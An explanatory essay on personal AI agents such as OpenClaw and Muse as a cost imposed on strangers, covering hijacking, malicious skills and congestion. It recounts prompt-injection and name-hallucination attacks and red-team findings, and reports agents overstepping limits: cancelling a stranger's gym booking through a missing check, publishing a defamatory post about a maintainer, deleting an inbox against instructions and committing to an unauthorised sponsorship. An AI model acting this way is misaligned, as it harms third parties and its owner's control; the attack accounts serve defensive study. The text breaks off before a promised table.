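# Personal AI agents as a negative externality on shared infrastructure

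## What is a personal AI agent, and what is a negative externality?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that an individual, called its owner, sets up and gives tasks to. It has access to accounts, files or the web, and acts with little step-by-step approval. Typical tasks include answering a landlord's email, or watching a fare overnight and buying the ticket when the price drops. An agent that writes, books and buys on the open internet also affects third parties, who are people other than its owner and suppliers. When an agent books a table, for example, third parties include the restaurant and everyone else trying to use the booking page at that moment. If running the agent harms third parties and the owner does not pay for that harm, economists call it a negative externality. The textbook example is the soot that falls on a factory's neighbours when it makes goods for its customers.

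### How a personal agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. Because the model can only produce text, a second program, which engineers call the harness, carries out actions for it. The harness sends the model the owner's request and a list of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line (a text window through which a program can do almost anything on a computer). The model replies with one step, such as opening an airline's website. The harness carries out that step and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. This loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs the owner's approval. Since nobody writes the steps in advance, the agent can handle a booking form it has never seen, but its owner cannot know beforehand exactly what it will do.

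Three more parts make the agent personal. It holds passwords and keys, so it can act inside the owner's accounts, and a website often can't easily tell the agent from the owner. It has a memory, in effect notes that the harness feeds back to the model in later sessions. It also has scheduled jobs, which start the loop at set times while the owner sleeps or works. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes all three in Muse, the personal agent that Meta sells to the public. Each Muse runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, where it can also build its own tools, edit itself and launch sub-agents to share the work.

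Owners give an agent new abilities by adding skills, which are add-ons often written by strangers. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, compares skills to apps or plug-ins, except that the agent itself chooses when to use a skill and how to chain several together. A small mistake in permissions can therefore affect many of the agent's actions. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate access control, which determines what data a program may read, from action control, which determines what it may do at the moment it acts. Ordinary software security has long experience with access control, but personal agents need action control as well.

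Personal agents also have a weakness that ordinary software mostly lacks. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text, with no firm separation between them. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting text in an email, web page or document, which the agent follows as if it were the owner's instruction. The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026) describes how Salt Labs, a security research team, attacked an agent service called Manus. The researchers emailed a test account that Manus could read. When the email plainly told Manus to run some code, it refused. When they disguised the code as a string of symbols and asked Manus to decode it to read the message, Manus decoded and ran the code, and the team obtained the keys to the account's Gmail and Google Drive.

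The programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb is that this becomes dangerous when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and any system with all three is open to data theft. An agent that reads its owner's mail, looks things up and writes replies has all three by design, and removing any one would make it much less useful. Sheasha, writing for Meta, acknowledges that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads.

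### From OpenClaw to the mass market

OpenClaw is an example of this design with few restraints. The developer Peter Steinberger released it as free, open-source software in November 2025. It was called ClawdBot and Moltbot before it got its current name. It runs on the owner's own computer and connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and Discord. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, noted that it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. Its skills come from ClawHub, a public repository.

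It spread quickly in early 2026, chiefly among developers and hobbyists, though it is hard to say how many people ran it. The most widely repeated figure came from Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, which had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week of its launch. One owner can register many agents, so this figure is a poor guide to the number of owners. People installed the software casually in those early months. James Wilson, the technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he would not run such an agent without first isolating it from the rest of his machine and network, and that he thought "a lot of people are just spinning this up on their laptop". Some also left the agent's control panel open to the whole internet.

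In February Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that it was a good thing hobbyists were going first. The hobbyist stage ended about seven months later, when Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, free for most uses. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent fills out forms and negotiates on its owner's behalf, keeps working after the owner closes the app, and asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, at first for paying customers only. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Smaller companies such as Town and Instinct also sell agents, and the Korean firms Naver and Kakao are expanding theirs.

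On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Plus costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Dots can now also sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

The best adoption figures are for Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that a quarter of them used it daily, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated a similar total of 10.2 million U.S. downloads, but also that only 30% of American users were still using Muse after seven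 days, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Internal Meta data from a few weeks after launch, reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, showed that just over 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in any way. Harm to strangers depends more on the number of agents at work than on the number of downloads, and in Muse's first weeks the number at work was probably in the low millions.

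### Private cost, external cost and the corrective charge

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox in bulk anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her loss was a private cost rather than an externality because she had chosen to run the agent. The subscription fee and the hours an owner spends on setup are also private costs. If the agent had sent her colleagues' confidential messages to strangers, the colleagues' loss would have been an external cost.

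Most agents harm nobody on most days, so it is useful to measure external cost as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability times its size. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $5,000 of damage to outsiders has an external cost of $5 a year, even if nothing ever goes wrong. Social cost is private cost plus external cost. An owner who weighs only the private cost will run some agents that are not worth their social cost, and a later model of owners' choices can be used to estimate how many. If the owner has to compensate the victims in full, the external cost becomes a private one, and the owner weighs the full cost.

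Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, proposed the classic remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), a corrective charge equal to the expected external cost. Suppose an agent is worth $25 a month to its owner, costs him $20 and imposes $8 of expected harm on other people. He runs it because he comes out $5 ahead, although everyone taken together is $3 worse off. An $8 charge makes him stop. His neighbour, who gets $60 of value from the same agent, pays the charge and keeps running it, as she should. The charge is meant to prevent use that does more harm than good, not to eliminate all harm. The difficulty is that someone has to know the expected harm to set the charge.

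### Why the parties cannot simply bargain

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) showed that a charge is sometimes unnecessary. In his best-known example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat his crop. Four steers destroy $10 worth a year, and a fence costs $9 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he puts up the fence to save a dollar. If it does not, the farmer puts it up for the same reason. When rights are clear and bargaining is cheap, two parties will find the least costly arrangement whoever the law holds liable, although the law still determines which of them ends up poorer.

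Coase thought that bargaining was usually costly. The parties have to find each other, agree on terms, write them down and check that everyone keeps to them. An agent's owner and the strangers it might harm cannot even find each other in advance. The owner does not know who the victims are until after the harm, and often not then. The victims may see only a slow website or an odd message, with nothing to connect it to a particular agent or its owner. The stakes are also too small for anyone to open negotiations. If $5 a year of expected harm is spread over ten thousand people, each has a twentieth of a cent at stake. Even if someone did start negotiating, each of the ten thousand would do better to let the others pay for the owner's precautions and benefit for free.

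Large parties can bargain more effectively. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a shared standard for how people's agents deal with a business's agents. This is roughly the bargain Coase had in mind, with a few big firms settling the terms for millions of customers. It leaves out volunteer-run forums and people whose inboxes fill up.

### When a stranger's loss is only competition

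If an agent buys the last ticket to a concert at the advertised price and within the purchase limit, another fan loses the chance to go, but the hall is as full as it would have been. If many agents bid the price up, buyers lose what the seller gains. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and do not count it as a loss to society, because money or seats change hands and nothing is wasted.

The answer changes if the agent reserves forty seats while its owner decides, so that some stay empty on the night, or reloads the sales page so often that the site stalls for everyone else. These cases waste seats, server time and other people's evenings, and no one gains what the strangers lose. Theft is different, because a thief who hijacks an agent and empties a stranger's account does gain what the victim loses. But the thief has no claim to the money, so it is sensible to count the victim's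 loss in full.

Races to buy tickets are harder to classify. If every fan needs a fast agent to stand a chance, the money fans spend on speed is a real cost because it produces no extra seats, even though each purchase is fair. People without agents will also lose out more often, which may be a good reason to sell tickets by lottery. But those losses only reflect who gets the seats, so including them in an estimate of external cost would inflate the total.

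### What the agents share

"Shared infrastructure" here means things that many people use at once and few pay for per use. Network capacity is the clearest example, since traffic from one machine can crowd out traffic from others. Websites and booking systems also count. They were built for people clicking at human speed, and agents now use the same interfaces, though Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects the market to move away from that eventually. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and offer to improve, depend on the attention of a few maintainers, many of them unpaid. Email has a similar imbalance, because a message costs almost nothing to send but takes a person time to read. Trust in messages is a less tangible example. People act on a message from a friend's account because it nearly always comes from the friend, and each time an agent or a thief writes from such an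 account, messages from all the others become a little less believable.

Suppliers have stronger commercial reasons to protect their customers than to protect these common goods. Muse's purchase protections cover the buyer's lost parcels and returns. Muse also has Sentinel, a separate program that must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel may well prevent some harm to outsiders too, but Meta presents it mainly as a safeguard for the owner.

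In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, security expert Hed Kovetz worried that agents "could be taken advantage of" or could go beyond their owners' instructions. Either can hurt someone who never chose to have an agent. We therefore need to ask whether agents impose an external cost, leaving aside fair competition, and if so, how large it is for one agent and for millions, and who can reduce it most cheaply. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in The Korea Daily, puts the responsibility on the companies that release agents and wants governments to act quickly. Holding the company responsible is at least practicable with Muse, because the company designs and runs the system. An OpenClaw owner runs the software on a laptop at home, so the cheapest precaution might be one taken by the owner, the firm that supplies the model, or the website the agent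 uses.

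## How can a hijacked agent harm people other than its owner?

An attacker who takes over a personal agent can use its owner's passwords, messages and reputation. News stories about such takeovers often fail to distinguish between exposure, compromise, harm to the owner and harm to third parties. An agent is exposed if an attacker could reach it, and compromised once an attacker controls it. The attacker may then harm the owner, for example by emptying their bank account, or third parties, for example by tricking the owner's friends. Only the harm to third parties is an externality. Researchers have counted tens of thousands of exposed agents, but almost nobody has counted the third parties harmed.

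### From a careless setup to a stranger's loss

Imagine that the treasurer of a children's football club uses an agent to answer parents and chase unpaid fees. She runs it on a rented server and leaves its control panel open to the internet. A thief finds the panel, reads a few weeks of messages, and has the agent tell forty parents that the club has changed banks. The message comes from her real account and mentions the right amounts, so some of them pay. The treasurer is embarrassed but may not lose any money. The parents, who didn't choose to run an agent, bear nearly all of the loss.

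An open control panel is the simplest way in, because an attacker can give the agent orders directly. If the panel is closed, the attacker may still get in through a software flaw until the owner installs the update. Closing the panel and updating the software don't stop a malicious skill, because the owner installs it. Prompt injection requires no access to the machine. OpenClaw is vulnerable to both direct orders and orders hidden in emails or web pages, according to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*.

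An attacker who hijacks an agent can do whatever the agent can. With OpenClaw that may include reading stored passwords, taking over websites where the owner is logged in, and sending messages as the owner on WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Who is harmed depends on what the attacker does next. If he drains the owner's cryptocurrency wallet, the owner bears the loss. If he copies the mailbox, he also gets what other people wrote to the owner in confidence. If he uses the machine to attack other computers, the attacks will be traced to the owner. If he uses its computing power, the owner pays the bill, and other people are harmed only if the attacker uses that power against them.

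### Counting exposed agents

In February 2026 the security firm SecurityScorecard searched the internet for OpenClaw control panels and found 40,214 exposed instances at 28,663 IP addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. In 12,812 of them, a known flaw would let an attacker take over the host computer remotely. The firm also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches and 1,493 to known vulnerabilities. Part of the cause was that OpenClaw, by default, accepted connections from any network rather than only from the owner's computer. Its developers had fixed three serious flaws on 29 January, but Techzine noted that most instances were still running older versions.

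News reports added that 63% of the deployments were vulnerable, but that figure does not follow from these counts. The 12,812 instances open to takeover are 32% of all instances, or 45% if measured against the smaller number of addresses. The 63% was probably calculated from the 23,505 instances that showed an active control panel, since 549, 1,493 and 12,812 add up to 14,854, which is 63% of 23,505. If SecurityScorecard calculated it this way, it counted a link to a past breach as a vulnerability and assumed that no instance fell into more than one group.

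SecurityScorecard's own article, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, puts the vulnerable share at 35.4%. That matches a slightly later snapshot, reposted by HEAL Security, of 15,200 panels and 42,900 addresses. The figure is still imprecise because it divides panels by addresses, but "about a third" is much easier to defend than 63%.

The total also kept changing. SecurityScorecard's first search, which looked for the panel's page title, found 24,034 instances. A search for the panel's browser-tab icon raised this to 40,214. In the same week as the firm's report, the news article *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reported the team's new total. Much of the rise probably came from searching more of the internet, since the firm was updating its count every 15 minutes as the scan continued. Jeremy Turner,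 who runs threat research at SecurityScorecard, attributed the growth to new people installing the software, but new users are unlikely to explain all of a more than threefold increase within days.

The newest count, from Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, is more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw panels. The figure comes from ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Axios story from 13 October. Exposure may have fallen since February, or Censys may count more strictly than SecurityScorecard. Either way, tens of thousands of panels were still open eight months after the first warnings.

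None of these scans shows that anybody broke in. The 549 instances are the strongest hint of a break-in, and SiliconANGLE (2026) read them as a sign that attackers had already compromised some of the systems. But an address can turn up in the records of an old breach that has nothing to do with the agent running there now. The scans also cannot distinguish private owners from companies. SecurityScorecard tied some instances to organisations in finance, health care and government, and 45% of them ran on Alibaba's cloud.

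The scans also miss some agents at risk. One of the flaws fixed in January let an attacker take control of an agent whose panel was closed to the internet if the owner clicked a malicious link. The number of victims could therefore be lower or higher than the number of exposed panels.

### Malicious skills and invented names

Criminals have put malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill store, where one count found 824. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes more that turned up in June 2026, including two that steal data from Macs. The number of malicious skills available is weak evidence of how many people installed one. The owner usually suffers the first loss, when the thief copies their passwords. Third parties are harmed later, if the thief uses those passwords to write to them or read their messages.

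*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to spread such skills much more widely, which a July 2026 news story covered under the name "HalluSquatting". Language models sometimes make up names, so when an owner asks for a popular skill, the agent may guess the wrong name for it in the store. If an attacker has already registered that name, the agent installs the attacker's skill instead. The owner typed nothing incorrectly and may never notice.

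The team tried 14 skills ten times each on OpenClaw, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 127 of the 140 attempts, the agent chose a name that anyone could register. The team then tried four different models on the second-most-downloaded skill in the store, a tool for vetting other skills. None of the 40 attempts installed the right skill, and 38 produced the same wrong name. An attacker who registered that name could therefore catch owners who use different models from different companies.

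Spira and colleagues put harmful code into a skill on their own test machine. One version copied the owner's conversations to an outside address, and another gave an outsider control of the computer. On OpenClaw, the whole sequence, from the request to the harm, succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials, with ten trials for each combination of model and attack. The lowest rate was for GPT-5.4 Codex, which read the skill's code before running it and sometimes refused.

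HalluSquatting demonstrates an attack, but the botnet in its title is only a prediction. The team uploaded only harmless copies of genuine skills to the public store and later removed them, so they never tested whether ClawHub's checks would catch a harmful one. They argue that those checks are easy to get around, and the 824 malicious skills suggest that they are right.

The laboratory rate does not apply to everyone who uses the store, though. The vetting tool had 212,000 recorded installations, so many people evidently do reach the genuine skill. In the tests, a freshly installed agent with no memory received only a request to install a skill by its display name. Owners who copy the exact name from the store's page would avoid the problem.

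### Other people's mail in "Agents of Chaos"

Sometimes an attacker can make an agent misbehave just by asking. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and free use of the command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The team published eleven failures as case studies.

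Several of these cases mainly hurt the owner. An outsider asked one agent to keep a secret, and the agent wiped its own email setup to get rid of the message. The owner had to reinstall the email setup, but the message was still in his online mailbox.

Other failures hurt people who had written to the agent. One researcher obtained emails through an agent he did not own without exploiting a software flaw or using a stolen password. He told it he was running out of time and needed a list of recent emails, and it gave him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for more, it gave him the full text of nine emails between other people.

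In another case, the team planted private details in the mailbox of an invented owner. The agent refused a direct request for the owner's Social Security number, but when asked for the email containing it, the agent handed over the full text, including the number. It also exposed a conversation containing a personal secret of someone who had corresponded with the owner. In a further case, agents passed libellous claims to one another.

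The leaks are a clear example of a negative externality. A correspondent cannot check how the recipient has configured his agent, and may not know that he has one. She could protect herself only by no longer writing to people about private matters, which would be a far greater burden than the few minutes an owner needs to restrict who can give his agent orders.

Shapira and colleagues did not estimate how often this happens. They were looking for failures, and they gave the agents more freedom than a careful owner would. Both mail leaks came from agents running Kimi K2.5. The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help fake the sender of an email. In the case with planted details, the leaked secrets belonged to an invented character and a member of the team. The study shows that a stranger's letter can leak this way, but it does not document a loss to anyone outside the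 experiment.

### Attackers looking for free models

In October 2026, news sites reported on an AI agent that hijacked exposed AI models and mined cryptocurrency, based on a report Symantec's Threat Hunter Team published on 21 October. The team had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looks like an unprotected AI service. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), somebody sent the decoy a complete set of working instructions over the summer. Under these instructions, the model was to search for targets, break into them, steal data and passwords, and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

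In this scheme, the attacker uses the hijacked model for planning and other tools to break into separate machines, which then do the mining. The model's owner pays for the computing, as Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, while the attacker stays anonymous and avoids a ban from the model's supplier. The owners of the newly infected machines also pay, though they have no connection with the exposed model. A mining script that reached the decoy a day after the instructions seems to have been meant for camera servers.

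Symantec observed a real attack, in which criminals sent working instructions to a decoy they thought was a live victim. The decoy carried none of them out, so we cannot tell from the report whether the tool ever infected anyone. The attackers were also after exposed models rather than personal agents. Their targets included self-hosted model servers, companies' gateways to paid models, and forgotten test systems.

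Owners of personal agents risk this if they run the model on their own machine and leave it open, or if they leak the key to a paid model. Infosecurity Magazine reported that some OpenClaw users were already leaking such keys through their control panels in February.

Other firms' decoys have caught similar attempts. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three separate operators used exposed decoy servers to run hacking tools between March and May 2026. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* adds that attackers were aiming hijacked systems at other people's live systems. At least one such attack on a real target was blocked before it could finish (Zenity Labs, 2026). On 12 June, the security firm Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Sysdig also cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running models on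 one's own computer.

Large totals of "requests" or "attack attempts" make the problem look bigger than it is. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but most came from people looking around, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) describes 14 decoys that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only checked what was there, such as which models the server offered. Only about 6% of the addresses, fewer than 700, ever asked a model to generate anything. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, so a careless owner has little time before an attack.

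### Where the evidence stops

The losses investigators have confirmed fall mostly on the owners of hijacked systems, many of them companies. Stolen access to AI models has left victims with cloud bills of hundreds of thousands, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* describes a company's AI gateway that in June showed signs of mining cryptocurrency for an intruder.

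In February, Turner predicted that "somebody will try to make a botnet out of these exposures", meaning the open OpenClaw panels. A botnet aimed at AI services appeared in July, though it was still at an early stage, according to QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*. NadMesh is close to what he predicted, but it does not show that anyone has used personal agents to attack strangers.

The strongest official-looking statement is an entry in the OECD's incident database, *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches*. It classes the exposures as an incident, meaning that harm has already happened, and refers to active exploitation and stolen credentials. However, an AI system wrote the text, and the entry does not say how many victims there were or how many of them were not owners.

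A complete case would identify a particular person's agent, show that an attacker controlled it, and trace a stranger's loss back to it. None of the work described here does all three. The closest is the blocked attack that Zenity Labs saw, but the hijacked system was a decoy the researchers had set up.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that strangers are safe. The parents in the football club would report an ordinary payment fraud, and neither their bank nor the police would have much reason to ask whether an agent had sent the message. Someone whose confidential email leaks may never find out. Until investigators start asking about agents, such losses will be recorded, if at all, as ordinary fraud or data theft.

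The true figure may also be lower than the scans suggest, because an external cost should include only harm that would not have happened anyway, and attackers have other options. If one owner closes his model server, a criminal who wants free computing power can use any of the other 175,000, and his eventual victims are no better off. A trusted account is harder to replace. A thief who wants to fool those forty parents needs the treasurer's account, and a thief who wants a correspondent's secret needs a mailbox that contains it. A careless owner therefore probably endangers other people mainly through the messages and relationships he has handed to his agent, and much less through the power of his computer.

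## How can an agent that nobody has hijacked harm strangers?

A personal agent can also harm third parties when no attacker is involved. It can overreach, pursuing its owner's goal at someone else's expense, for example by cancelling a stranger's booking to make room. Agents can also cause congestion, where individually harmless uses of a shared service add up to harm, for example if thousands of agents reload the same page. Unlike hijacking, overreach has already produced two cases with a specific victim, although the evidence for one comes almost entirely from the agent's owner.

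### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his OpenClaw agent to book his morning gym classes. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, soon found a way to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, so he asked whether the agent could move him up.

Before a booking system cancels a reservation, it should check that the request comes from the person who holds it. This system apparently lacked that authorisation check. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the agent tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. The cancellation went through, and Andrew moved from fourth to third. When he told the agent to undo this, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age. He later had the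 agent report the flaw to the software's supplier.

The stranger lost the most, giving up first place in the queue and perhaps the class itself. Andrew moved up one place, as did the two people between him and the stranger, though those two had done nothing. The supplier had a flaw to fix, and the gym had a wronged customer. Andrew lost very little. "I didn't beat myself up about it," he said, as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The class was probably just as full as before, so nothing was wasted. But the people who moved up had no right to the stranger's place, so this was not fair competition, and the stranger's loss counts in full, as with theft. In money, that loss may be no more than the price of one class.

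Andrew's request was part of the problem, because unless someone drops out, a person can move up a waiting list only at the expense of the people ahead. But he had only asked whether it was possible, and the agent answered by trying it on a real person. It could have told him about the missing check without exploiting it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes the same pattern in dozens of recent breaches, in which agents improvised ways to reach objectives that people had set. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, linked the case to "specification gaming", where an agent achieves a goal in a way that conflicts with what its user intended, and advised that a person should approve such actions (ASD, 2026).

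### How much was the software's fault?

An authorisation check, a basic part of such software, would have stopped the agent from removing anyone. It would also have protected the stranger from every other member and agent. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI had only found the vulnerability faster than a human would, and had not created it.

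The agent needed minutes, whereas few gym members would spend an evening probing an API to get into a class, and many of those able to do it would think it wrong. Agents therefore make it worthwhile to exploit flaws previously not worth anyone's time. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, expects AIs to find and exploit any vulnerability there is. Small businesses' websites probably have a great many vulnerabilities. One of Schneier's readers mentioned a family friend with no software background who was building his own website to rent out a holiday home.

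The supplier could have prevented this particular harm most easily, though that doesn't settle who should be legally liable. There are thousands of such suppliers, however, and a model that refuses to cancel strangers' bookings protects people on all their sites. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that the latest models from top laboratories usually reject this sort of behaviour.

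Nobody independent has confirmed Andrew's account, though it is plausible because missing authorisation checks are common. Many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software answered Engadget's request for comment. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* lists the case as an incident, but an AI system wrote that assessment.

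Sometimes an agent's overreach harms its owner. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros. An owner who has lost money this way will set a spending limit. Andrew's agent gave him no comparable reason to protect the next person on a waiting list.

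### An attack on a volunteer

The better-documented case is from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. An OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent the project a pull request (a proposed code change), which Shambaugh closed because matplotlib requires a human who understands each change. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

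Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute and had to withdraw the article because an AI tool had made up its quotations from him. The project gained nothing. Shambaugh had set the task aside as practice for new programmers, and describing it had taken him longer than writing the code would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having.

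The agent's owner came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set the agent's personality included "Don't stand down" and a rule against being unpleasant. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

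It is still unclear whether the agent acted alone. Its activity log shows 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack published eight hours in, which Shambaugh considers good evidence that no human was writing. After the owner came forward, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. If the owner ordered it, this was ordinary harassment carried out with a faster tool. The harm to Shambaugh was the same either way, and he could not find out who the owner was.

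### Too many good reports

Agents can cause congestion even when none of them behaves badly. The best record of this comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that manufacturers build into phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project's workload almost every week.

In 2025 people used AI to send curl long, confident reports of security flaws that did not exist. By July only about 5% of that year's submissions had been genuine. According to figures from Stenberg collected by CoClaw, each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team between 30 minutes and three hours each, which comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Stenberg tried requiring people to declare their use of AI on a form, but LWN reported that they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried bans, but a banned user could open a new account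 the next day. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

Then the reports improved, and the workload grew. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in May that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that their quality was higher than ever. His wife had begun to worry about his hours, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July and reopened on 3 August (*curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва*, 2026). For a time in October, about ten reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

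curl's maintainers can't simply ignore AI vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that the reports are typically accurate, and that leaving real flaws unfixed would betray curl's users. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he estimates that each issue takes hours to days of work, and that better reports take longer. He adds that maintainers also receive duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code.

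A new, accurate report may well do more good than harm, because everyone who uses curl benefits from the fix. But a handful of people do the work for billions of devices, and a duplicate report adds to that work without any benefit. The burden of each report also depends on how many others are waiting. Suppose reports arrive at random and a team can handle ten a week. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(10 − *a*) weeks, where *a* is the average number of reports arriving each week. That time rises from a fifth of a week when five reports arrive each week to a whole week when nine do.

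The delay to other reports rises much faster. When *a* reports arrive each week, one extra report delays all the others by a combined *a*/(10 − *a*)² weeks. That is 0.2 weeks when five arrive and nine weeks when nine arrive, although the sender does the same thing in both cases. Once more than ten arrive each week, the backlog grows until the team stops accepting reports.

It is hard to say how much of this load comes from personal agents, because neither curl nor matplotlib has published a breakdown. Some of it comes from companies. On 5 November a scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, 44 of them rated low in severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Curl had signed up for the scan, so this was not an imposition on strangers. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, produced another 22 issues. By the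 time of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. The other reports come from professional researchers, people who paste in a chatbot's answer, and people whose agents do all the work. Shambaugh saw matplotlib's low-quality contributions shift from pasted text towards fully autonomous agents around the time OpenClaw became popular.

Their defences also affect people who have no agent. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes this change entirely to the flood of reports. The project also allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI, so a careful programmer with three fixes ready has to hold one back.

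### Page loads and personal agents

Websites can become congested in the same way. Imagine that 2,000 people hope for a cancelled pitch at a popular campsite. If each of them checks the booking page three times a day, the site serves 6,000 pages a day. If each has an agent that checks once a minute, it serves about 2.9 million, even though no single agent adds a noticeable load and there are no more pitches than before.

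Personal agents load a site differently from company crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk for search engines or for training models. A crawler fetches many pages and often identifies itself, while a personal agent may fetch one page repeatedly while signed in as its owner, so it looks like an unusually active customer. A site's count of "bot traffic" will therefore tend to include crawlers and miss personal agents, so it is a poor measure of the harm that owners cause.

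About 2.5 million people were using Meta's Muse daily in October. If one in a hundred of them had it check a page every minute, that would make about 36 million page loads a day. This traffic would be negligible if it were spread across the web, but it could bring down a small site if it were concentrated on one campsite or concert. The site could remove most of the load by emailing people when a place comes free.

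### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when several people's agents need the same limited resource. In 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, it compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another.

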